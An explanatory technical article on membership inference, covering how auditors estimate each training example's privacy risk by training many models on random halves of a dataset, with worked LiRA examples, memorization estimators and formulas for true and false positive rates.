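# Estimating each training example's privacy risk by training many models on random halves of a dataset

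## What is membership inference, and why measure it for each example?

Membership inference means trying to determine from a trained machine-learning model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. An example is a single item in a dataset, such as a labelled photograph or a patient's record. Examples in the training set are called members, and all others are non-members. Models tend to make more confident predictions on members, and a membership inference attack is any procedure that uses this difference to guess whether an example is a member.

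Some examples are much easier to detect than others, so an average over a whole dataset can hide the people most at risk. To measure each example's risk separately, an auditor can train hundreds of models, each on a different random half of the same dataset. Each example is then in the training set of about half the models. For each example, the auditor can check how well an attack distinguishes the models trained on it from the rest.

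### Origins in genetics

The idea of membership inference is older than its use on neural networks. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed how to detect a person of known genotype in a pool of DNA, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. The summary statistics of a medical study combine participants' data in much the same way, and the operators of many genome databases responded to the paper by withdrawing statistics they had made public.

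A year later, *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) tested the method on people who belonged to neither of the two groups being compared, which the original work had not done. At a setting that should have produced 5% false alarms, the test wrongly placed 69% of 200 such people in one of the groups. True members and outsiders had clearly different scores, but it was hard to know where to set the cutoff between them. The same problem later arose in machine learning.

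Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, posed the problem for an attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its predictions. They excluded facts that hold across a whole population. If a model learns that a visible trait is linked to a genetic disease, it exposes everyone with the trait, including people whose data was not used in training, and the model's creator can't prevent this by choosing different training data. Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone.

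### When membership matters

If a hospital trains a dosing model only on patients with HIV, anyone who has a patient's blood results and discovers that they were in the training set also learns the patient's diagnosis. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives a similar example of a study of patients with a rare disease, and adds that attackers can use membership inference as part of extracting training data from a model.

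The harm from membership inference depends on what the attacker already knew. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical models in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*. If the attacker's record already lists the patient's diagnosis, learning that the record was in the training set adds little.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) question how much of a threat these attacks pose. They argue that an inference endangers privacy only if it is unequivocal. A training set is usually a sample of some population, so another person may share whatever the attacker knows about the target, and the target can plausibly deny having been included. They also warn that developers who treat attack success as a privacy metric may overestimate the risk and harm their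 models with unnecessarily strong defences. The warning is fair, because a measured detection rate describes what a well-equipped attacker could do under stated conditions, not how likely anyone is to do it.

### The game

Researchers state those conditions as a game between a challenger, who trains a model, and an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses the following version.

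1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the population that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the example to the attacker, together with its correct label.
4. The attacker queries the model, draws more data from the same population if that helps, and answers "member" or "non-member".
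5. The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

These terms favor the attacker, who receives the whole example and can sample from the same population as the challenger. They also require someone who knows whether the example was in the training set. *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacking image generators, points out that nobody can observe true membership for a deployed model, so any evaluation needs a controlled setting.

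### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Most attacks compute a score for each example and label the example a member if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members.

Suppose an attack gives four members the scores 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and four non-members the scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. Lowering the threshold catches more members and raises more false alarms:

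| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

Four non-members are far too few to establish a false positive rate of zero. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Here the member scores higher in 13 of the 16 member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

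An attacker who wants to accuse a particular person of being in a dataset cares mostly about the left edge of that curve, where false alarms are rare. The reason is that members are usually a small minority of the people who might be in the data. If a fraction p of the candidates are members, the share of "member" verdicts that are right, called the precision, is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

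In a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 are members, the toy attack at threshold 0.75 flags 75 members and 225 non-members, so three in four of its flags are wrong. Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member, which requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR.

Differential privacy defends against membership inference by limiting the TPR an attack can reach at a given FPR. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one training example changes the probability of any outcome of the training procedure by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. It follows that no attack on any example can have a TPR above e^ε × FPR + δ, so with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% correctly identifies at most about 0.27% of members.

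This is an upper bound, and the real exposure can be well below it. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes a training procedure whose ε and δ allow a TPR of up to 99.95% at an FPR of 10%, while a full analysis of the same procedure lowers that limit to 61%. An auditor cannot learn from either figure which examples come near the limit.

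### The loss attack and its failure

The simplest attack, the loss attack, uses the model's loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Because training lowers the loss more on members than on other examples, the attack classifies an example as a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold.

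Carlini and colleagues tested the loss attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 of the photographs, with the usual precautions against overfitting, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The classifier reached a respectable 92% accuracy on new images. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the attack was right about 60% of the time. This figure, called balanced accuracy, looks like a modest but real leak.

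They then looked at the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the evidence for membership should be strongest. The attack was right on 48% of them, slightly worse than random guessing. It was right on all of the 1% with the highest losses, which it labelled "non-member". The attack's 60% accuracy came largely from recognising images that the model had not trained on, which is of little use for finding members. At an FPR of 0.1% it found no members, and its TPR beat random guessing only once the FPR had passed 20%.

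Some photographs are harder for a model than others. Suppose a plain picture of a ship has a loss of 0.01 if the model trained on it and 0.02 if it did not, while an oddly cropped picture of a frog has losses of 0.3 and 3.0 (these numbers are invented). A single cut-off of 0.1 for both always labels the ship a member, even when it is not one, and never labels the frog a member, even when it is. Yet the frog is the more exposed image, because its loss changes much more depending on whether the model trained on it. A cut-off of 1.0 for the frog alone would give the right answer every time.

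When Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, they found that some images had low loss whether or not the model had trained on them, while others had much lower loss when they were included in training. Some unusual images were easy to fit, with a high loss when left out and a very low one when included. These are the ones an attacker can identify as training images.

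### Equal averages, unequal harm

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether an attack is reliable for some users, and this would be true even if every photograph were equally difficult. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average success rate, because Attack A's is 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%.

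Attack B is worthless in practice. Attack A severely compromises the privacy of one user in a thousand, or a thousand people in a dataset of a million patients. AUC barely distinguishes the two attacks because it averages over all false positive rates, including rates too high for a careful attacker to tolerate. By AUC, Attack A ranks below the loss attack.

The same researchers found a similar contrast when they re-ran earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. One of these, by Long and colleagues, makes confident guesses only about examples that look unlike the rest of the data. Its balanced accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 59.4% for the loss attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, it found 2.2% of the members, while the loss attack found none. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR. This is a better summary than balanced accuracy, but it still covers many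 examples at once, so a person cannot learn from a TPR of 2.2% whether they are among the 2.2%.

### Giving each example its own comparison

To judge whether a loss of 0.3 is low for the frog, an attacker needs to know what losses the frog gets from models that did and did not train on it. The attacker can estimate this with shadow models, which Shokri and colleagues introduced. These are imitations of the target model, the one under attack, that the attacker trains on similar data. The attacker cannot see the target's training set but knows exactly which examples went into each shadow model. The attacker runs examples through the shadow models, labels each output "in" or "out" according to whether the model trained on that example, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's outputs. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records,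 the method reached a median accuracy of 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's.

This early form of the attack learns one rule for each class. It compares a frog image with frog images in general, so it can mistake one that is easy to classify for a member. Later attacks use the shadow models to calibrate for each example separately. An example's IN models are the shadow models trained with it, and its OUT models are those trained without it. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues set each example's threshold midway between its average loss under the IN models and its average loss under the OUT models. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, fits a bell curve to each group's outputs and compares the target model's output with both curves. Jebreel and Sánchez report in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) that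 LiRA is still widely regarded as the state of the art when an attacker can train enough shadow models.

The CIFAR-10 results from Carlini and colleagues show what the change of comparison is worth:

| Attack | Basis of comparison | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | One threshold for all examples | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | Examples of the same class | 59.6% | 0.3% |
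| Sablayrolles and colleagues | The example's own IN and OUT models | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| LiRA | The example's own IN and OUT models | 63.8% | 8.4% |

In the third row, calibrating each example separately gave the attack lower balanced accuracy than the plain loss attack but made it far better at finding members with few false alarms. Choosing between the two by balanced accuracy would therefore have meant picking the wrong one. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still says that a single loss threshold is weak because it confuses easy non-members with true members.

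The game above draws a new example in every round, so even an attack that treats each example separately can still produce a single success rate for the whole dataset. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) points out that results from such a game cannot support conclusions about an individual record, and defines another game that keeps the same record in every round. Each time, the challenger draws fresh data, trains one model with the record and one without, and uses a coin flip to choose which model the attacker sees. The resulting TPR and FPR measure the attack's performance on that record alone.

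Per-example risk estimates are still averages over the other data in the training set. This matters because a record can stand out in one dataset but not in another. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) reports that averaging across datasets leads auditors to misclassify a substantial number of records as low risk.

The fixed-record game is also impractical unless the same models can be used for every image. Playing a hundred rounds separately for each of 50,000 images would mean training ten million models. At the six minutes that Carlini and colleagues give for a single CIFAR-10 model, that would take more than a century of computing.

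## How do random halves give every example member and non-member observations?

A model that trains on 25,000 of 50,000 photographs is an IN model for those 25,000 and an OUT model for the rest. An auditor therefore doesn't need to train separate models for each photograph. Each run on a new random half adds one observation, IN or OUT, of every photograph.

### The membership table and the score table

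The auditor keeps two tables, each with one row per model and one column per example. The membership table shows which examples go into each model's training set, and the auditor fills it in before training any models. After training, the auditor fills in the score table by running every example through every model, including the examples that the model never trained on.

Take four photographs and six models, where each model trains on two photographs. There are six ways to choose two photographs out of four. If the auditor uses each way once, every photograph is in exactly three training sets (1 means in, 0 means out):

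| Model | Ship | Frog | Truck | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Carlini and colleagues compute each score as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A score of 0 means 50% confidence, 4.6 means 99%, and −2.9 means about 5%. The scores below are invented, but the ship and the frog have roughly the same losses as in the earlier example. Bold marks the scores from IN models.

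| Model | Ship | Frog | Truck | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4.9** | **1.3** | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | **4.1** | −2.5 | **3.2** | −0.2 |
| 3 | **4.8** | −3.3 | 1.5 | **2.0** |
| 4 | 4.3 | **0.6** | **2.7** | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | **1.1** | 2.2 | **2.6** |
| 6 | 3.9 | −2.9 | **3.4** | **2.3** |

The frog's column in the membership table has a 1 in rows 1, 4 and 5, so its IN scores are 1.3, 0.6 and 1.1, which average 1.0. Its OUT scores, from the other three rows, are −2.5, −3.3 and −2.9, which average −2.9. The frog's two groups are far apart, but the ship's overlap. The ship's IN and OUT averages are 4.6 and 3.9, and the groups overlap because model 2, which trained on the ship, gives it 4.1, while model 4, which did not, gives it 4.3.

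Model 1 gives an IN score for the ship and the frog and an OUT score for the truck and the cat. Each model scores all four photographs, so six models give 24 scores. Training three IN and three OUT models separately for each photograph would require 24 models to get the same number of scores.

### What sharing the models saves

At a realistic scale, an auditor might want 128 IN models and 128 OUT models for each of 50,000 examples. Training separate models for each example would take 50,000 × 256 = 12.8 million training runs, while the shared design takes 256. At six minutes per model, as before, that is about 146 years of computing compared with just under 26 hours.

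Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues report a similar figure in their 2026 study of LiRA. Training 256 CIFAR-10 models one after another on a single consumer graphics card took about 29 hours, and running the attack took another four or five. The training runs are independent, so an auditor can also spread them over several machines, as long as every machine uses the same membership table.

The number of trainings no longer depends on the number of examples, but 256 trainings can still require a lot of computing. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) points out that each shadow model needs as much computing as one original training run. That is tolerable for a model that trains in six minutes, but not for one that takes weeks.

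### Feldman and Zhang's estimator

Researchers have also used the shared design to study memorization. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, wanted to test a theory of Feldman's, that models must memorize rare examples in order to be accurate. For that they needed a number for each example. The memorization score of example i in a dataset S is

mem(i) = P(a model trained on S labels i correctly) − P(a model trained on S without i labels i correctly).

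The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the model's initial weights. An example that models label correctly only when they have trained on it scores 1, and an example they always label correctly scores 0.

Measuring this directly requires removing each example in turn and retraining. Estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings, so 50,000 examples at σ = 0.1 would take about five million. Feldman and Zhang instead drew t random subsets, each containing m of the n examples, and trained one model on each. Their estimate for an example is the share of its IN models that label it correctly minus the share of its OUT models that do.

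They set m to 70% of the dataset. They trained 4,000 models each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on ImageNet (about a million larger photographs). Each CIFAR-100 example had about 2,800 IN models and 1,200 OUT models. By their timings, each CIFAR-100 model took four hours to train on one graphics processor, so all 4,000 took about 16,000 processor-hours.

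They also proved a limit on the error. With p as the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n, the expected squared error of any one estimate is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2.

The first two terms come from averaging over a limited number of IN and OUT models. The last accounts for the small chance that the random draw leaves an example with too few of either. For p = 0.3 and t = 4,000, the total is about 0.0012, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.035 on a score that ranges from −1 to 1. The total depends on the dataset size n only through the fraction m/n, so 4,000 models would also be enough for a dataset ten times larger with the same fraction.

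The real error should be smaller than this. The proof uses one group of models only for the IN average and another, trained on subsets with one example fewer, only for the OUT average. That keeps the number of other examples equal on both sides. Feldman and Zhang dropped this precaution and used every model for both purposes, because one example more or less among tens of thousands makes practically no difference. (It makes a large difference in the toy case, where the frog's IN models have one other photograph to learn from and its OUT models have two.)

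Earlier that year, *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) used a similar arrangement for attacks. Each of its 50 shadow models was trained on a random half of the 5,000 tested examples, plus other data to fill up the training set, so each tested example had about 25 IN and 25 OUT models.

Carlini and colleagues then repeated Feldman and Zhang's experiment using random halves of the dataset, and recorded losses instead of right and wrong answers. Losses can show the effect of training on examples like the ship. Every model in the toy table labels the ship correctly, so its memorization score is 0, even though training on it raises the models' confidence. The frog's memorization score is 1. *Counterfactual Memorization* (2021) later extended the score to language models, with whole documents as the examples.

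### Why the other examples average out

With two random halves of 50,000 photographs, around 25,000 photographs are in one half but not in the other, and any of them might affect how a model handles the frog. So we can't learn much about the frog's own effect by comparing a single IN model with a single OUT model.

Averages over many models do better, for the same reason that randomised medical trials work. The models are like patients, and including the frog in the training set is like giving the treatment. Suppose the dataset contains a second photograph of the same frog. Because the auditor assigns the two photographs independently, the second is in about half of the first one's IN models and about half of its OUT models. It therefore raises both averages by about the same amount and has little effect on the gap between them. Every column of the membership table is a trial of this kind,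 and all the trials use the same models.

The balance is only approximate. The second photograph might turn up in 70 of the 128 IN models and 60 of the 128 OUT models, which would widen the gap a little. Such imbalances matter less as the number of models grows. Adding models doesn't remove the scatter that the other examples cause in individual scores. That scatter should remain, because an attacker who doesn't know the rest of the training set faces it too.

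### What is lost against removing one example

The gap between the averages differs slightly from the original memorization score, which measures how much the frog matters when all the other photographs in a fixed dataset are present. The gap measures how much it matters on average when a random half of the others is missing.

Random halves and the full dataset can give quite different estimates of risk for an example with a few lookalikes. Suppose the full dataset has two other photographs from which a model could learn to recognise the frog. Removing only the frog changes little, because both lookalikes remain. In random halves, both are missing about a quarter of the time, and then a model can learn the frog only from the frog itself. The random-half estimate therefore tends to overstate how exposed the frog is in a model trained on everything. Subsets of 70% reduce the problem, since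 both lookalikes are missing only 9% of the time.

Smaller training sets also produce weaker models. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiments, models trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3% accuracy on new images, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on all of it. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out values. That may be right for most examples, but checking it for a whole dataset would take millions of trainings, which is why they needed a substitute.

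An auditor with spare data can avoid some of this. In the arrangement with 5,000 tested examples, each is still in half of the training sets, but the filler data keeps those sets at full size. The missing lookalikes are still missing unless the filler contains some.

### Why half?

If closeness to the full dataset were all that mattered, the auditor would train on 99% of it each time. But then an example would have hardly any OUT models. Suppose that an example's IN scores and OUT scores both have variance σ², and that each of N models includes the example with probability p. There are about pN IN scores and (1 − p)N OUT scores, so the variance of the difference between their averages is roughly

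σ²/(pN) + σ²/((1 − p)N) = σ² / (N × p(1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so that is where the variance is smallest. The first two terms of Feldman and Zhang's error bound have the same form. For 256 models:

| Share of the data in each training set | IN models per example | OUT models per example | Variance compared with halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 128 | 128 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 179 | 77 | 1.2 |
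| 83% | 213 | 43 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 243 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 253 | 3 | 25 |

The penalty is mild near the middle, so 70% was a reasonable choice for researchers who wanted to stay close to the full dataset and could train thousands of models. The 83% row comes from Carlini and colleagues' experiment on public models trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They drew 50,000 of the 60,000 images for each shadow model, which left an average of 43 OUT models per image. With so few, the attack worked best when they estimated one spread for all images instead of one for each.

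Half is not exactly optimal when the two variances differ. If an example's OUT scores have twice the standard deviation of its IN scores, the best fraction of models to train on it is one third, though using half raises the variance by only 11%. The best fraction would also vary from example to example, and all the examples have to use the same models.

Feldman and Zhang mention another argument for using half of the dataset. They relate the half-size version of their estimate to the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit for a joint result among its contributors. The average they describe is actually the closely related Banzhaf value, because it gives equal weight to every subset, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. Both values measure what an example contributes across many possible datasets, not just the auditor's.

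### Coin flips or exact halves

The simplest way to fill in the membership table is to toss a fair coin for every cell. With 256 models, each example has 128 IN models on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, so about 95% of examples have between 112 and 144. This imbalance does little harm, since a split of 112 and 144 increases the variance by less than 2% over an even split.

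With fewer models, coin flips are more likely to put an example in every training set or in none. With only eight models, the chance is 1 in 128. In a dataset of 50,000, about 390 examples would have no OUT models or no IN models, so the auditor could not estimate their privacy risk.

The auditor can easily put each example in exactly half of the training sets by shuffling the list of models separately for each example and adding the example to the training sets of the first half. Carlini and colleagues use this exact balance too. If the auditor balances only the number of models per example, the training sets still vary in size, but for 50,000 examples the standard deviation is only about 112 around an average of 25,000.

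Some experiments also need control over the rows. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) studies training in which examples have different privacy budgets, so every shadow model's training set must contain the right mix of budgets. No simple formula produces a table that meets all the conditions at once, so the researchers fixed the make-up of each training set exactly and let each example appear in about half of their 512 models.

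Coin flips remain common, and they have the small advantage of making each example's presence in a training set independent of the others'. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) uses them to draw one more training set than the attack needs. Each model then serves as the target once, with all the others as its shadow models. The membership table records what each target trained on, so the auditor can check every guess the attack makes. With 257 models, the auditor can measure how often the attack detects the frog across the roughly 128 targets that trained on it, and how often it raises a false alarm across the rest.

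## How are one example's true and false positive rates computed?

To measure how exposed the frog is, the auditor needs only the frog's column of the score table and the matching column of the membership table. LiRA uses them to guess, for each model, whether the frog was a "member" or "non-member" of the training set. The frog's TPR is the share of its IN models for which LiRA guesses "member", and its FPR is the share of its OUT models for which LiRA guesses "member".

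### From confidence to score

The auditor first runs the frog through every model and records p, the probability that the model gives to the correct label. LiRA goes on to describe each group of scores with a bell curve, and probabilities don't fit one, because they cannot pass 0 or 1 and tend to crowd against those limits. The loss, −log p, has the same trouble at one end. As models become more certain of the right answer, their losses bunch up near zero, while the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) stay evenly spaced:

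| Confidence p | Loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 6.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

When Carlini and colleagues plotted all three quantities for CIFAR-10 models, only the log-odds looked like two bell curves. They ran the attack with several scores and found that the TPR at low FPRs varied by orders of magnitude between them, while the AUC stayed between 68% and 72%.

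In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence of 0.999999999 rounds to exactly 1, which makes its log-odds infinite. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by replacing 1 − p with the sum of the probabilities of all the wrong labels. If that sum is one billionth, the score is 20.7. This method requires the model's probability for every label, which some services don't release. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares attackers who see all the probabilities, only the correct label's, or just a list of plausible labels, and shows that the attack generally weakens as the output carries less information.

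Image models usually train on flipped and shifted copies of each picture as well as the original, so querying those copies too improves the attack. On CIFAR-10, adding the mirror image raised LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR from 5.6% to 7.5%, and using 18 copies raised it to 8.4%. Using all 162 possible copies brought no further gain.

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, so it can have several correct labels. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) rescale the model's outputs to sum to one, add up the rescaled outputs for the conditions that are present, and use this total in place of p.

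### LiRA, one target at a time

With the scores in hand, the auditor goes through the following steps for each example.

1. Choose one model as the target and set its score s aside.
2. Compute the mean and variance of the example's remaining IN scores, μ_in and σ_in², and of its remaining OUT scores, μ_out and σ_out².
3. Compute the height at s of the bell curve with the IN mean and variance, and divide it by the height at s of the OUT curve. The result is the likelihood ratio Λ.
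4. Return "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold, and "non-member" otherwise.
5. Put the target back, choose the next model, and repeat until every model has been the target once.
6. Count the "member" verdicts among the IN models and among the OUT models.

The target's own score must be left out of the fit. Otherwise it would pull its group's curve towards itself and make the attack look better than it is. A real attacker couldn't include the score because they wouldn't know which group it belongs to. Rotating the target requires no extra training, only a new mean and variance for each group. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) rotates through 64 models in this way.

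Here is the rotation for the ship, using the six models from the toy score table. Two or three scores are too few to estimate a spread, so the calculation assumes a standard deviation of 0.4 for every group. With equal spreads the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out) / σ² × (s − midpoint of the two means).

| Target | Trained on the ship? | Score s | IN mean of the others | OUT mean of the others | log Λ |
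|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | 4.9 | 4.45 | 3.90 | 2.49 |
| Model 2 | Yes | 4.1 | 4.85 | 3.90 | −1.63 |
| Model 3 | Yes | 4.8 | 4.50 | 3.90 | 2.25 |
| Model 4 | No | 4.3 | 4.60 | 3.70 | 0.84 |
| Model 5 | No | 3.5 | 4.60 | 4.10 | −2.66 |
| Model 6 | No | 3.9 | 4.60 | 3.90 | −1.53 |

With a threshold of 0 on log Λ, the attack detects the ship in two of its three IN models and raises a false alarm on one of its three OUT models, so the TPR is 67% and the FPR is 33%. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the false alarm, and the attack still detects the ship in the same two IN models. For the frog, log Λ is 37 or more for the IN models and −37 or less for the OUT models, so any threshold between those values separates them perfectly.

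The test uses a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same score has a higher TPR at the same FPR. This guarantee holds for the true IN and OUT distributions, which the fitted curves only approximate, but the curves still help a lot in practice. On CIFAR-10, the simpler method of comparing s with the midpoint of the two means had a TPR of 1.7% at 0.1% FPR using losses and 1.9% using log-odds. Fitting bell curves to the log-odds raised the TPR to 5.6%. On CIFAR-100, switching from losses to log-odds lowered the midpoint method's TPR from 7.4% to 2.8%, but fitting the curves as well raised it to 24.1%.

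Each example needs its own threshold. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, Aerni and colleagues choose a threshold at which the attack falsely returns "member" in at most 0.1% of the training runs without that photograph. The photograph's true positive rate is then the share of training runs with the photograph in which the attack returns "member".

### Attacking without IN models

An attacker may train shadow models first and only later learn whose record to look for. Those models are all OUT models for that record. Carlini and colleagues' offline version of LiRA makes do with them by asking how unusual the target's score would be for an OUT model:

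Λ_off = Φ((s − μ_out) / σ_out).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A value of 0.999 means that one OUT model in a thousand would score higher than the target. For the ship, model 1 gets 0.994 and model 4 gets 0.933. With a cut-off of 0.95, the offline attack flags models 1 and 3, the same two that full LiRA flags with a threshold of 1.

At 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10, the offline attack reached a TPR of 7.1%, compared with 8.4% for the full version. If the OUT scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.999 in the offline attack gives an FPR of 0.1% for every photograph. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) use this property in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* to make results comparable across examples. With the full ratio, one threshold on Λ can give very different FPRs for different photographs.

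Full and offline LiRA are equally strong on a single example if its IN and OUT scores have equal spreads and training on the example raises its score. Both tests then amount to a cut-off on the raw score, which the auditor can set to give the desired FPR. If training lowers the score, the offline test fails because it still takes high scores as evidence of membership. An auditor who trains models on random halves already has IN models, and needs them to measure the TPR even when studying an offline attacker.

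### Replacing the count with a formula

Counting requires many models to reach very low FPRs. With 128 OUT models, the smallest FPR above zero is 1/128, or about 0.8%. Aerni and colleagues used counting at an FPR of 0.1% by training 20,000 models. Each photograph then had about 10,000 OUT models, so this FPR corresponded to about ten false positives per photograph.

The alternative is to trust the bell curves and calculate the rates from them. Suppose the IN and OUT scores have the same standard deviation σ, and call μ_in − μ_out the gap. For an FPR of a, the cut-off must lie far enough above the OUT mean that only a share a of OUT scores exceed it. That distance is 2.33 standard deviations for a = 1% and 3.09 for a = 0.1%. The IN curve sits higher by the gap, so the share of IN scores above the same cut-off is

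TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + gap/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.001) = −3.09.

The AUC is the probability that a random IN score exceeds a random OUT score. The difference between two such scores also follows a bell curve, with the gap as its mean and σ_in² + σ_out² as its variance. The probability that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(gap / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

This formula allows for different spreads. Knolle and colleagues use it to compute an AUC for each record in seven medical datasets, with 200 models per dataset. For the ship, with a gap of 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.4, the formula gives an AUC of 0.89. Counting directly gives the same value to two decimal places, since the IN score is higher in eight of the nine IN/OUT pairs.

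Two photographs might both have scores with a standard deviation of 1 and an average OUT score of 0, which corresponds to 50% confidence. Training on the first raises its average score to 3, or 95% confidence, while training on the second raises its average only to 0.5, or 62% confidence.

| | Gap of 3 standard deviations | Gap of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | Φ(−3.09 + 3) = 46% | Φ(−3.09 + 0.5) = 0.5% |
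| TPR at 1% FPR | Φ(−2.33 + 3) = 75% | Φ(−2.33 + 0.5) = 3.4% |
| AUC | Φ(3/√2) = 0.98 | Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64 |

An attacker who accepts one false alarm in a thousand would detect the first photograph in almost half of the models trained on it. That is a serious exposure, but the attack fails more often than the photograph's AUC of 0.98 might suggest. The second photograph is close to safe from such an attacker. Its AUC of 0.64 reflects many small differences in confidence, none large enough to justify concluding that a model was trained on it.

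The count and the formula describe slightly different attackers. A counted TPR includes the errors an attacker makes when fitting curves to a limited number of shadow models. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) derives the TPR formula for an attacker with infinitely many shadow models, who makes no such errors. The paper also shows that the formula works for scores that don't follow a bell curve, as long as the IN and OUT scores have the same shape and the auditor replaces Φ with that shape's distribution function. But the auditor has to know the shape, including the tail beyond the cut-off, which is hard to estimate from 128 OUT scores.

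Some people contribute several records, and an attacker who detects any one of them in the training set learns that the person's data was used. Knolle and colleagues therefore give each patient the highest AUC among that patient's records. They also draw random halves of the patients, so each training set contains either all of a patient's records or none. They had first drawn random halves of the records, which underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records, because an OUT model for one of a patient's X-rays could still be trained on another that looked like it.

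### When the two spreads differ

If σ_in and σ_out differ, the likelihood ratio no longer rises steadily with the score. The curve with the larger spread is the higher one in both tails, so an extreme score in either direction counts as evidence for that group. Jälkö and colleagues give the exact rates. The verdict depends on how far the score lies from the point

m = (μ_out σ_in² − μ_in σ_out²) / (σ_in² − σ_out²).

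The attack returns "member" for scores far from m if the IN scores have the larger spread, and for scores close to m if the OUT scores do. The TPR and FPR are then computed from a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared distance of a normally distributed variable from a fixed point.

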